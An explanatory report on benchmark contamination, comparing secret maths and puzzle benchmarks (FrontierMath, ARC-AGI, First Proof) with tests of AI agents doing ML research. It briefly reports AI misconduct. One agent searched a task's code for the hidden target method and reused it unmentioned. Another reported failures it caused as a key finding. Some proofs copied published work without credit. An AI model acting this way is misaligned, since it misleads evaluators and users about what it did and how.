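# What contamination-resistant maths and coding benchmarks teach about evaluating AI on machine learning research

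## What is benchmark contamination, and why are ML research tasks a special case?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models and track their progress. A mathematics benchmark may have a few hundred problems with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. The collection of text for each model stops at a date called the training cutoff. Anything put online before that date may be in the training data, including benchmark questions and answers.

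Contamination means that a model got information about a test's answers in some way other than by using the ability being tested. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates this with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by using the answer key. For a commercial model, nobody outside the company can search the training data to find out which happened.

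### Five routes

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes to contamination. Four occur during training and differ in what the leaked information is about: the test item, the source it was written from, the event that settled its answer, or the general kind of item. In the fifth, the model picks up the answer during the test.

Direct contamination, the familiar kind, means that the training data included the test item itself, in any wording. For maths, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites GSM1k, a careful re-creation of a well-known set of school word problems, on which accuracy dropped by up to 8%. Rewording the items gives no protection. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model's scores to those of the much stronger GPT-4. In machine learning (ML), a comparable case is MLE-bench,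 which consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site that hosts public data-science competitions. Each task is a contest page that was public before the benchmark existed. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) does not count MLE-bench among the benchmarks free of possible contamination.

Derivative contamination occurs when a test item is secret but the source it was based on is public. A mathematician might write a private problem around a lemma from a published paper, and a model that has read the paper would already know the trick. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a well-documented case in ML research, from a test called InnovationEval by the research group Epoch AI. An agent (a model that works on its own with tools) had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself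 from its earlier mistakes. The first two models tested had not seen the SDPO paper. Newer models came out before Epoch finished the write-up, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, searched the starting code for the string "SDPO".

With temporal contamination the item may be brand new, but the outcome it asks about became known before the training cutoff. A problem about whether some conjecture holds turns into a memory test once a proof is in the training data. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a GPT-2 language model in the shortest time, gives an ML version. Zhao, Magka and Jiang (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned its history into 19 tasks, in each of which the agent receives one record's training script and tries to reproduce the next improvement. Every one of those improvements was already public. (The case shades into the derivative one,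 since the records are also the source of the tasks.)

Distributional contamination occurs when a model has trained on so many items similar to those in a test that the test no longer measures what its makers intended, even though the test items are new and no particular fact has leaked. In maths, the usual example is GSM-Symbolic, where models with high scores on word problems often failed once researchers changed the names and numbers. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) shows how this could happen in ML research. Models trained on example runs from 555 automatically generated ML tasks gained about 4% on average in later tests. The gain may well reflect real learning, but it becomes contamination if the later test is supposed to show how a model handles an unfamiliar kind of problem.

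Acquired contamination happens when a model obtains the answer during the run, from files, the web or elsewhere. A model with a search tool can look up a competition problem and find a forum thread with the solution. An ML agent can similarly find the paper behind its task, which is why Garikaparthi and colleagues blocked 160 web addresses connected with the papers they used.

| Route | What leaks | Usual remedy |
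| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The item, in any wording | Keep the item unpublished |
| Derivative | The source of the item | Trace sources; write items that no single source answers |
| Temporal | The outcome | Use only questions still unresolved at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | The pattern | Vary or regenerate items and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | Clean and isolate the test environment; read the transcript |

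The main claim of Angulo and colleagues is that a private test set closes only the first route. This follows from their definitions, since keeping the test set private does not prevent contamination through a public source, a public outcome, a familiar pattern or a web search during the test. The argument does not show how much each route inflates scores in practice, and the categories are hard to apply. Two outside coders who applied them to published evaluation reports agreed poorly about acquired contamination, often because they differed on whether the question arose. None of the 38 documents in the final count addressed all five routes.

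### What an ML research task looks like

In an ML research task, an agent designs, runs and interprets machine learning experiments, usually over hours. A compact example is the public code repository that Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, gives the agent a working program that trains a small language model on a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. The agent may change anything in one file, including the model's architecture and the rule that adjusts its weights. It then trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the loss, a measure of prediction error, on text kept out of training. The loss is in bits per byte:

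bits per byte = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word), the sum runs over all tokens in the text, and B is the length of the text in bytes. Better predictions give a lower number. The agent keeps a change if it lowers the number and discards it otherwise. It tries about 12 changes an hour.

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that one agent ran 700 such experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Those changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

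### How it differs from a maths problem

A typical maths benchmark problem has one correct answer, whereas the loss task is scored by how low the loss is, and very different programs can reach a low loss. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) built nine variants of Karpathy's set-up in *Auto-Research Arena*. In one, the agent looks for the smallest model that stays below 1.05 bits per byte within limits on computation and memory. The starting model had 50.3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team tried six harnesses (the software around a model that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and limits), all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The six results ranged from 13.2 to 17.8 million parameters, and all of them are acceptable.

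Pass/fail grading would hide those differences. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs of eight benchmarks. On one of them, ALE-Bench, contest scores separate the top ten agents, but all ten tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human.

Because research tasks have no single answer, a leak is also less certain to help. A model can repeat a leaked answer to a maths problem for full marks, but an agent given a leaked method still has to make it work. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5 a short description of the method that their benchmark withholds. In a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent reached 78.5% accuracy, slightly below its best run without the hint and well below the 86.8% of the baseline method it started from. In a task about splitting materials-science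 text into tokens, the hint seems to have helped a great deal. The agent reached 83% of the published result with it, compared with 49% in its best run without it. These numbers come from very few runs, though, and results vary between runs.

An agent's results can vary a lot between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that the success rate from a single run can shift by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is picked. The variation can be much larger on long research tasks. Three runs of the GPT-5 agent on the task about learning new categories averaged 30.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 37.4 points. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which reports repeated runs on ML problems from the sciences, finds that gains from routine engineering are stable and that gains from an insight vary more. On one problem, the agent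 found the decisive idea in two runs out of four. A model that remembered the idea from a paper might find it in all four runs, but if a model had a one-in-two chance of finding it unaided, it would also succeed in all four runs one time in sixteen.

More runs would help, but they take GPU time. Karpathy's experiments take five minutes each. In *FML-bench* (2026), a validation run may take up to 40 minutes and a full agent run a few days. Owen and Bye report that Epoch AI gave each of its first two models 3,000 GPU-hours for one task.

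This is partly why the benchmarks are small. *FML-bench* has 18 tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 candidate papers, filtered them automatically to 90, and kept five after checking by hand for objective grading, room for new ideas and realistic running times. If one of those five tasks leaks, a fifth of the benchmark is contaminated, whereas one leaked problem in a maths benchmark of several hundred barely changes the score.

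Researchers also use tools that no maths exam would permit. The agents in Garikaparthi and colleagues' benchmark could search the web, follow citations, and download papers, models and data sets, because a human researcher would do the same. Researchers build on other people's methods too, so it would be odd to call it cheating when an AI model does so. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) presents 100 open-ended problems from across the sciences, with up to 12 hours for each. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods from the relevant field.

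### When knowledge counts as contamination

Ding and colleagues argue that contamination is most serious for benchmarks of reproduction and discovery, because these take their targets from published papers that are very likely in the training data. But competent researchers are also expected to have read published papers. An agent that had read no ML papers would avoid this contamination, but it would be very bad at research.

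Under the definition from Angulo and colleagues, earlier access to information is contamination only when it lets the model reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability. Whether access counts as contamination therefore depends on which capability is claimed.

Remembering how a published training method works does little harm in the speedrun benchmark, because Zhao and colleagues want to know whether agents can reproduce known improvements. They even offer hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description in the style of a paper. On Xuan's problems, such a memory is an ordinary working resource, and an agent that merely recalled the expert solution would only match it. In InnovationEval, the same memory ruins the test, because Epoch AI wanted to see whether a model could come up with something new to it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score there by partly rebuilding SDPO, without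 mentioning that method. Its result fell short of the original, and it is fair evidence of how well the model can implement a method it knows but very little evidence that it can invent one.

Some cases fall in between. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had not seen SDPO, made a small improvement. According to Owen and Bye, it seems to have done this by copying earlier methods it had access to. They count this against the novelty of its result, which is reasonable, though many human researchers publish work put together in much the same way.

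Garikaparthi and colleagues let their agents search the web as it stood before October 2024, excluding pages about the target papers. This prevents contamination through search but cannot remove anything a model learned in training. To address that, the benchmark relies on papers from 2025 that probably appeared after the tested models' training cutoffs, an assumption that weakens with each newer model.

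Benchmark makers in maths, coding and puzzles have tried five defences against contamination. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems written by experts, keeps most of its problems unpublished. ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, relies on a private task set. LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests held after a model's training cutoff. GSM-Symbolic turns school maths problems into templates whose names and numbers can be changed. The most recent approach is to use problems that nobody has solved, so that there is no answer to leak.

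## Can ML research tasks be kept secret, as FrontierMath's problems are?

Expert mathematicians write FrontierMath's problems from scratch and vet them, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them unpublished to prevent direct contamination. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The collection now has 295 problems in the first three tiers and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of the 338 are public samples, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the rest.

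A model works on one problem at a time. It can reason and run Python code, using up to one million tokens, and then submits a short Python function called "answer", which takes no input and returns the solution, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The grading software runs the function for at most 30 seconds and awards one point for the right value and none otherwise. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) points out that guessing is close to useless because most answers are large integers or complicated real numbers.

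This format suits a secret test because nobody has to read a proof and few people need to see the problem. But a model can earn the point without doing the intended mathematics. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* mentions two problems by Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics. Models solved both validly, but used numerical shortcuts that Pantone had not intended.

### Who has seen the problems

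OpenAI has seen most of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know this, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train on the material.

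Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes what OpenAI had access to before the 2026 revision. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20.

That split allows a check, because a model that had trained on OpenAI's copies should do better on the 28 problems than on the other 20. The first row below combines two runs of GPT-5 Pro described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Each run solved six problems, though not the same six.

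| Model | Solved, of the 28 OpenAI had | Solved, of the 20 held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

Five of GPT-5 Pro's eight successes were on held-out problems, though these were the smaller group. This is mildly reassuring, since it at least shows that the model could solve Tier 4 problems OpenAI had never seen. But eight successes is a small sample. If they had been distributed at random across the 48 problems, five or more would have been on held-out problems about 18% of the time.

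The results do not rule out a leak either. Suppose two of the model's three successes on the 28 problems were due to OpenAI's access. Without that help, it would have solved one of the 28 and five of the 20 held-out problems, a lopsided result but quite possible if the held-out problems happen to be easier. There is some reason to think they are, because random placement would put ten or more of GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 successes in the held-out group only about 2% of the time.

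Epoch AI correctly said there was no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, but a modest leak would probably not have shown up. A model from a company without access to the problems would be a useful control. If it also scored higher on the held-out problems, by the same margin, the gap would reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and evaluators could allow for that when judging OpenAI's models.

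In Tiers 1 to 3 the gap is reversed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, a difference that Epoch AI says is not statistically significant. The held-out problems are also less protected in these tiers, because OpenAI had the text of every problem and could in principle have worked out the missing solutions itself.

### Saturation

Secrecy did not keep FrontierMath difficult. On Tier 4, its hardest tier, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in a single run, GPT-5.2 Pro 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. On the version that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model scored 98%, missing one problem. Models had nearly solved the hardest tier less than two years after Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024.

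OpenAI's exclusive access is unlikely to be the main reason scores rose, because Anthropic's model got most of the way to the same score without it. More likely, the models became much better at mathematics, which is what the benchmark was meant to measure. Even if its scores are valid, a secret test stops being useful once every strong model gets nearly everything right.

Keeping a problem secret also does not hide the published mathematics that could help solve it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. In Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know of the preprint. Epoch AI lets models look up papers, so this broke no rule, but the problem was easier than its author had believed.

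### Did secrecy hide the errors?

The June 2026 revision of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. Eight months earlier, it was still citing its original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty, and it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

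Secrecy may have made errors in FrontierMath's answer key harder to catch. When a benchmark is public, thousands of people may try the problems, and anyone who disagrees with an answer can say so. With FrontierMath, only Epoch AI, OpenAI and the mathematicians involved could notice errors.

But publishing the problems might not have helped much. An outsider would have needed the right specialism and hours or days to check a single hard problem. AI review would have been of little use while models could solve almost none of them. Some faults came to light only because models had improved. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, Epoch AI found issues with two problems that the model should have been credited with solving. Nobody has compared equally hard public and private problems, so we don't know how much secrecy alone delayed the discovery of faults. It probably contributed, and it left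 outsiders with no way to discover that the 7% estimate was far too low.

According to Digital Applied, the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly intact. Anyone who had used the old scores to judge how far AI was from research mathematics would therefore have been too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists two newer collections, FrontierMath: Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős, which avoid faulty answer keys because their problems are unsolved and have no answer key.

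More can go wrong in an ML research task than in a maths problem. The starting code may contain a bug, the training and test data may overlap, or the scoring script may reward something the designers did not intend. Checking a suspicious result can require rerunning the experiment on GPUs that a volunteer may not have. A private ML benchmark therefore needs at least as much checking as FrontierMath did, but fewer people can do it.

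### Hand-built ML tasks

RE-Bench is the closest ML counterpart to a set of original problems written by experts. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, built the benchmark's seven research environments by hand and released them in November 2024. In each, the participant gets a working but improvable solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs, and a way to score progress. Humans and AI agents work under the same conditions.

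*Evaluating frontier AI R&D capabilities of language model agents against human experts* reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, who scored above zero in 82% of them and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. Without these baselines, an agent's score on an open-ended task is hard to interpret. But collecting them took 568 hours of expert time, about 81 hours for each environment, on top of the work of designing it.

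METR has since put the environments and the agents' transcripts online, so other researchers can run the tasks and inspect the scoring, which they cannot do for most FrontierMath problems. But a model with a later training cutoff may have been trained on the tasks and some attempts at them.

Holding out a few environments would not have made much difference. FrontierMath's comparison between held-out and visible problems was already weak with 48 problems. With seven environments, perhaps three of them held out, one unusually easy task could decide the result. Results also vary between runs, so each environment would need many repetitions for the comparison to be informative.

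METR still uses tasks of this kind. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

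Random assignment controls for differences between the people, but not for differences in the models' training data. If Fable 5 had trained on a good solution to the task and Opus 4.6 had not, part of the speed-up would come from memory. There is no sign that this happened.

### Tasks inside the AI companies

AI companies have a much larger supply of secret ML problems, because their staff run into them every week. Some of these problems become tests, which the companies describe in system cards, the safety and capability reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test made up of 20 research and engineering problems from inside the company, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. In another OpenAI test, models try to reproduce code changes that the company's employees made. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude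 4 models report results on internal AI research suites, with tasks such as speeding up GPU programs and training a small language model faster.

This protects against leaks through the public web about as well as anything can, because the bug, the discussion of it and the fix may never have left the company. The tasks are also more realistic than most invented ones, since someone lost a day to each problem in OpenAI's set.

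The company that keeps the tasks secret also trains the models. Its internal code and discussions would be useful training material for a model that its researchers will use. The company can keep the test problems out of that material, but outsiders can't verify that it has. FrontierMath at least has an independent organisation that withholds some problems from the developer. For the internal suites, outsiders usually see only a short description and a score, which is too little to judge how hard the tasks are or whether the scoring is sound.

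Private ML suites also saturate. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, and that those tests could no longer help rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. FrontierMath's hardest tier also saturated a few months later.

A smaller organisation can test models on its own work too. Epoch AI has done so with tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the models' work against the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. The team treats anything below 100% as work a human would have to fix.

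In one failure particularly relevant to ML research, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader who looked only for a completed experiment and a clear conclusion might have passed this work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. None met the standard for employees. So models still had room to improve on these tasks when they had almost none on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, though the difference is probably due more to the tasks being open-ended than to secrecy. The tasks can also become too easy. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one on making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually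 produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

Epoch AI publishes much of what it produces, so the answer to a work task based on a finished report could be on its website. To avoid this contamination, work tasks have to draw on projects that are still in progress or will never be published.

### Extensions that nobody has implemented

An easier approach is to keep the background public and make only the last step new. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with 12 tasks, each based on a published ML paper with public code. For each paper, experts devised a follow-up experiment that nobody had yet implemented. The agent receives the paper, the code and written instructions, and has to change the code to run the new experiment. An automatic system then runs the changed code and checks the result against the outcome the team expects.

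In the first round of tests, all nine agents failed on most of the extensions. Hints from the experts helped, but the best success rate stayed below 40%. The agents were from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

The design prevents direct contamination as long as the reference solutions stay private and nobody else publishes the same extension. It offers less protection against derivative contamination, because the original code is public and another expert may well think of the same follow-up. As with the speedrun benchmark, this does little harm, because the instructions already specify what the agent should do.

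### Results that researchers have not yet published

Mathematicians often have proofs they have not yet made public, and First Proof, a project run by a group of research mathematicians, turns these into tests. For the first batch, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*, let anyone attempt them, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. OpenAI believed at least five of its proofs were probably correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The organisers did not formally grade the attempts or verify that the models had worked without human help.

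The second batch was much stricter. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked contributors for problems with a proof of at most eight pages that had never been online. Contributors could discuss a problem with an AI model only if the provider agreed to keep no data. They then tried every candidate on several strong models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and discarded two whose answers followed quickly from published work. None of those models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.

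The organisers ran four AI systems themselves and gave each up to 24 hours. Thirty mathematicians graded the proofs without being told which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven basically right.

AI systems can solve a secret problem by adapting published work. Richard Schwartz contributed a new problem whose solution was secret, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had solved in a published paper. He worded it so that a model could not simply apply his theorem, but three of the four systems solved it by adapting his published proof. Parts of some solutions followed his paper line by line, down to the labels in the argument, without crediting him.

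The other problem was about random processes and had taken its authors four to five weeks to solve. One system found a correct proof by a different route. The proof impressed the referees and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the authors' own. This is much better evidence of mathematical ability than another solved variant would be. Experts could recognise it only by reading the whole argument, because a check of the final answer would have scored the two successes the same.

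The screening step would be worth copying in ML, but it would work less well. Half an hour is often enough for a model to notice that a theorem follows from a known one, but it may take hours of training runs to find out whether a published training method already solves an ML task. A quick check could catch tasks where the model names the right method at once, but it would miss those where an ordinary method works only after some tuning.

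The ML study closest to First Proof is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which uses what it calls shadow evaluations. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading ML conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' own authors graded the output. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology post about the study, the researchers argue that most existing tests cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results.

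The result fits Epoch AI's finding that agents do worse on open-ended work, but it rests on only two papers. The graders also knew their own findings, which could make them undervalue a sensible answer that went in another direction. Using outside referees who don't know who wrote each answer, as First Proof does, would help guard against this, but it would make each case more expensive. Cases are already scarce because researchers have to share an unpublished idea with someone else's experiment, and the idea can be used only until their paper appears. First Proof published its second batch as soon as grading was finished and then needed new problems for a third.

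Unpublished ML results can also serve as forecasting questions, which are far cheaper. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of two research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Most of the pairs came from published papers. On these, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could search for related papers chose correctly 77% of the time. On unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

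The drop is not a reliable measure of the contamination effect, because the unpublished ideas differed in other ways and may have been harder to compare. The published test papers also appeared after the base model's training cutoff. The unpublished score is still more convincing than the published one, since no search could have found the outcome.

Forecasting eases the shortage of tasks. The researchers have already run the experiments, the model needs no GPUs of its own to answer, and failed ideas that would never become a paper are as useful as successful ones. About 50 pairs are enough to distinguish 63.6% accuracy from guessing, and a few research groups could supply that many between them. However, the test measures judgement about which ideas will work, so an agent could do well on it and still set a token limit so low that a fifth of its runs fail.

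## Is a private task set enough if models have trained on similar tasks?

A private task set stops a model from seeing the test tasks in advance, but the model may still have practised on thousands of similar tasks (distributional contamination). ARC-AGI's developers kept private sets for years, concluded that models had overfitted to them anyway, and then built a successor meant to prevent such overfitting.

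The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each task typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Every task has its own rule, so in principle there is nothing to study in advance. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds per task in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

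### Public, semi-private and fully private

eWeek reports that ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: one public, one semi-private and one fully private.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. These run on their companies' servers, so the foundation has to send every task to the companies through an API. ARC Prize requires each company to agree not to retain the data. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that some risk of leakage remains. If a company kept a log by mistake and later trained on it, outsiders would have no way of knowing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a data-retention requirement, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

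The foundation uses the fully private set for its annual ARC Prize contest on Kaggle. Entries run without internet access, which rules out any system that calls a commercial model. This keeps the tasks from leaking through an API, but it also prevents anyone from testing the strongest closed models on the best-protected tasks.

Sending private tasks through a company's API would expose more in ML research than in puzzle benchmarks. A puzzle shows the company only the question, whereas an ML agent sends its code, its error messages and the score of each attempt for hours. The log of a good run therefore contains a worked solution and the evidence that it works.

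### Overfitting without a leak

Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 even though the official scores came from private tasks. The private tasks were too similar to the public ones. eWeek describes the evaluation sets as independent and identically distributed, as if drawn at random from a single pool. This makes scores on the sets comparable, but it also means that practising on public tasks prepares models well for the private ones.

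*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could exploit this. The company has a model invent new puzzles in the ARC style and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeats. This can produce millions of puzzles. After enough of them, few private tasks will differ much from those the model has trained on, so it will have little left to work out during the test.

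The rules allow all of this, since the public training tasks are meant for training. OpenAI's o3 had trained on them when it scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, relied heavily on synthetic data.

The direct evidence of overfitting comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store each colour as a number, and the foundation's prompt did not mention ARC or which number stood for which colour. Yet the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which match ARC's numbers for both colours.

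This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence that the score was inflated. The colour code has been public since 2019, so a model could have learned it from the web without training on any synthetic puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also does not reveal a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or quantify how much it helped.

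CompressARC, a contest entry by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, shows what is possible without practice on other puzzles. It starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. But a large language model has learned much more than how to solve ARC puzzles, so the difference between its score and CompressARC's does not measure contamination.

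Work from 2026 on "soft contamination" studies reworded copies of test items in training data, which filters that search for matching text will miss. These copies count as direct contamination, but direct and distributional contamination can be hard to tell apart. An ARC puzzle with two colours swapped is arguably the same puzzle, while one with an extra step is different but similar. In ML, if the test task is to predict which customers will leave a bank, a tutorial on predicting which customers will leave a phone company might count as either.

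### A private set unlike the public one

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games, which the foundation calls environments. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can make a few kinds of move. It gets no instructions and has to work out what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

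The score depends on how many moves the agent needs. For each completed level it is

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of moves a typical successful human needed on a first try and a is the agent's number. An agent that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 scores 1%. The score for a level can't exceed 115%, and later levels count for more.

There are 25 public games and 110 private ones (55 semi-private and 55 fully private), whereas public tasks previously far outnumbered private ones. The private games are harder, and the designers deliberately gave them mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games, so practice on the public set should help less.

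The foundation never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

The designers also wanted each game to differ from the others and from existing video games. They compared pairs of games using a test based on program length. If a single program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

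### From under 1% to 99.9%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private set, at 0.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. The July figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

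| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A change in scoring explains almost none of this. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation made the human baseline less demanding in April, which added about half a percentage point.

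The harness explains much more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old messages instead of deleting them, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

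The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound because Opus 5 earned its score on the harder semi-private games. According to the same article, Chollet considers general settings acceptable if they are available to every API user, but not a harness built for the benchmark.

The foundation had good reason to exclude the second kind. It had paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report that a later harness called Schema reached about 99% on the public games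 without any change to the models' weights. For games where the first model scored below 80, they ran a second model and kept the better result.

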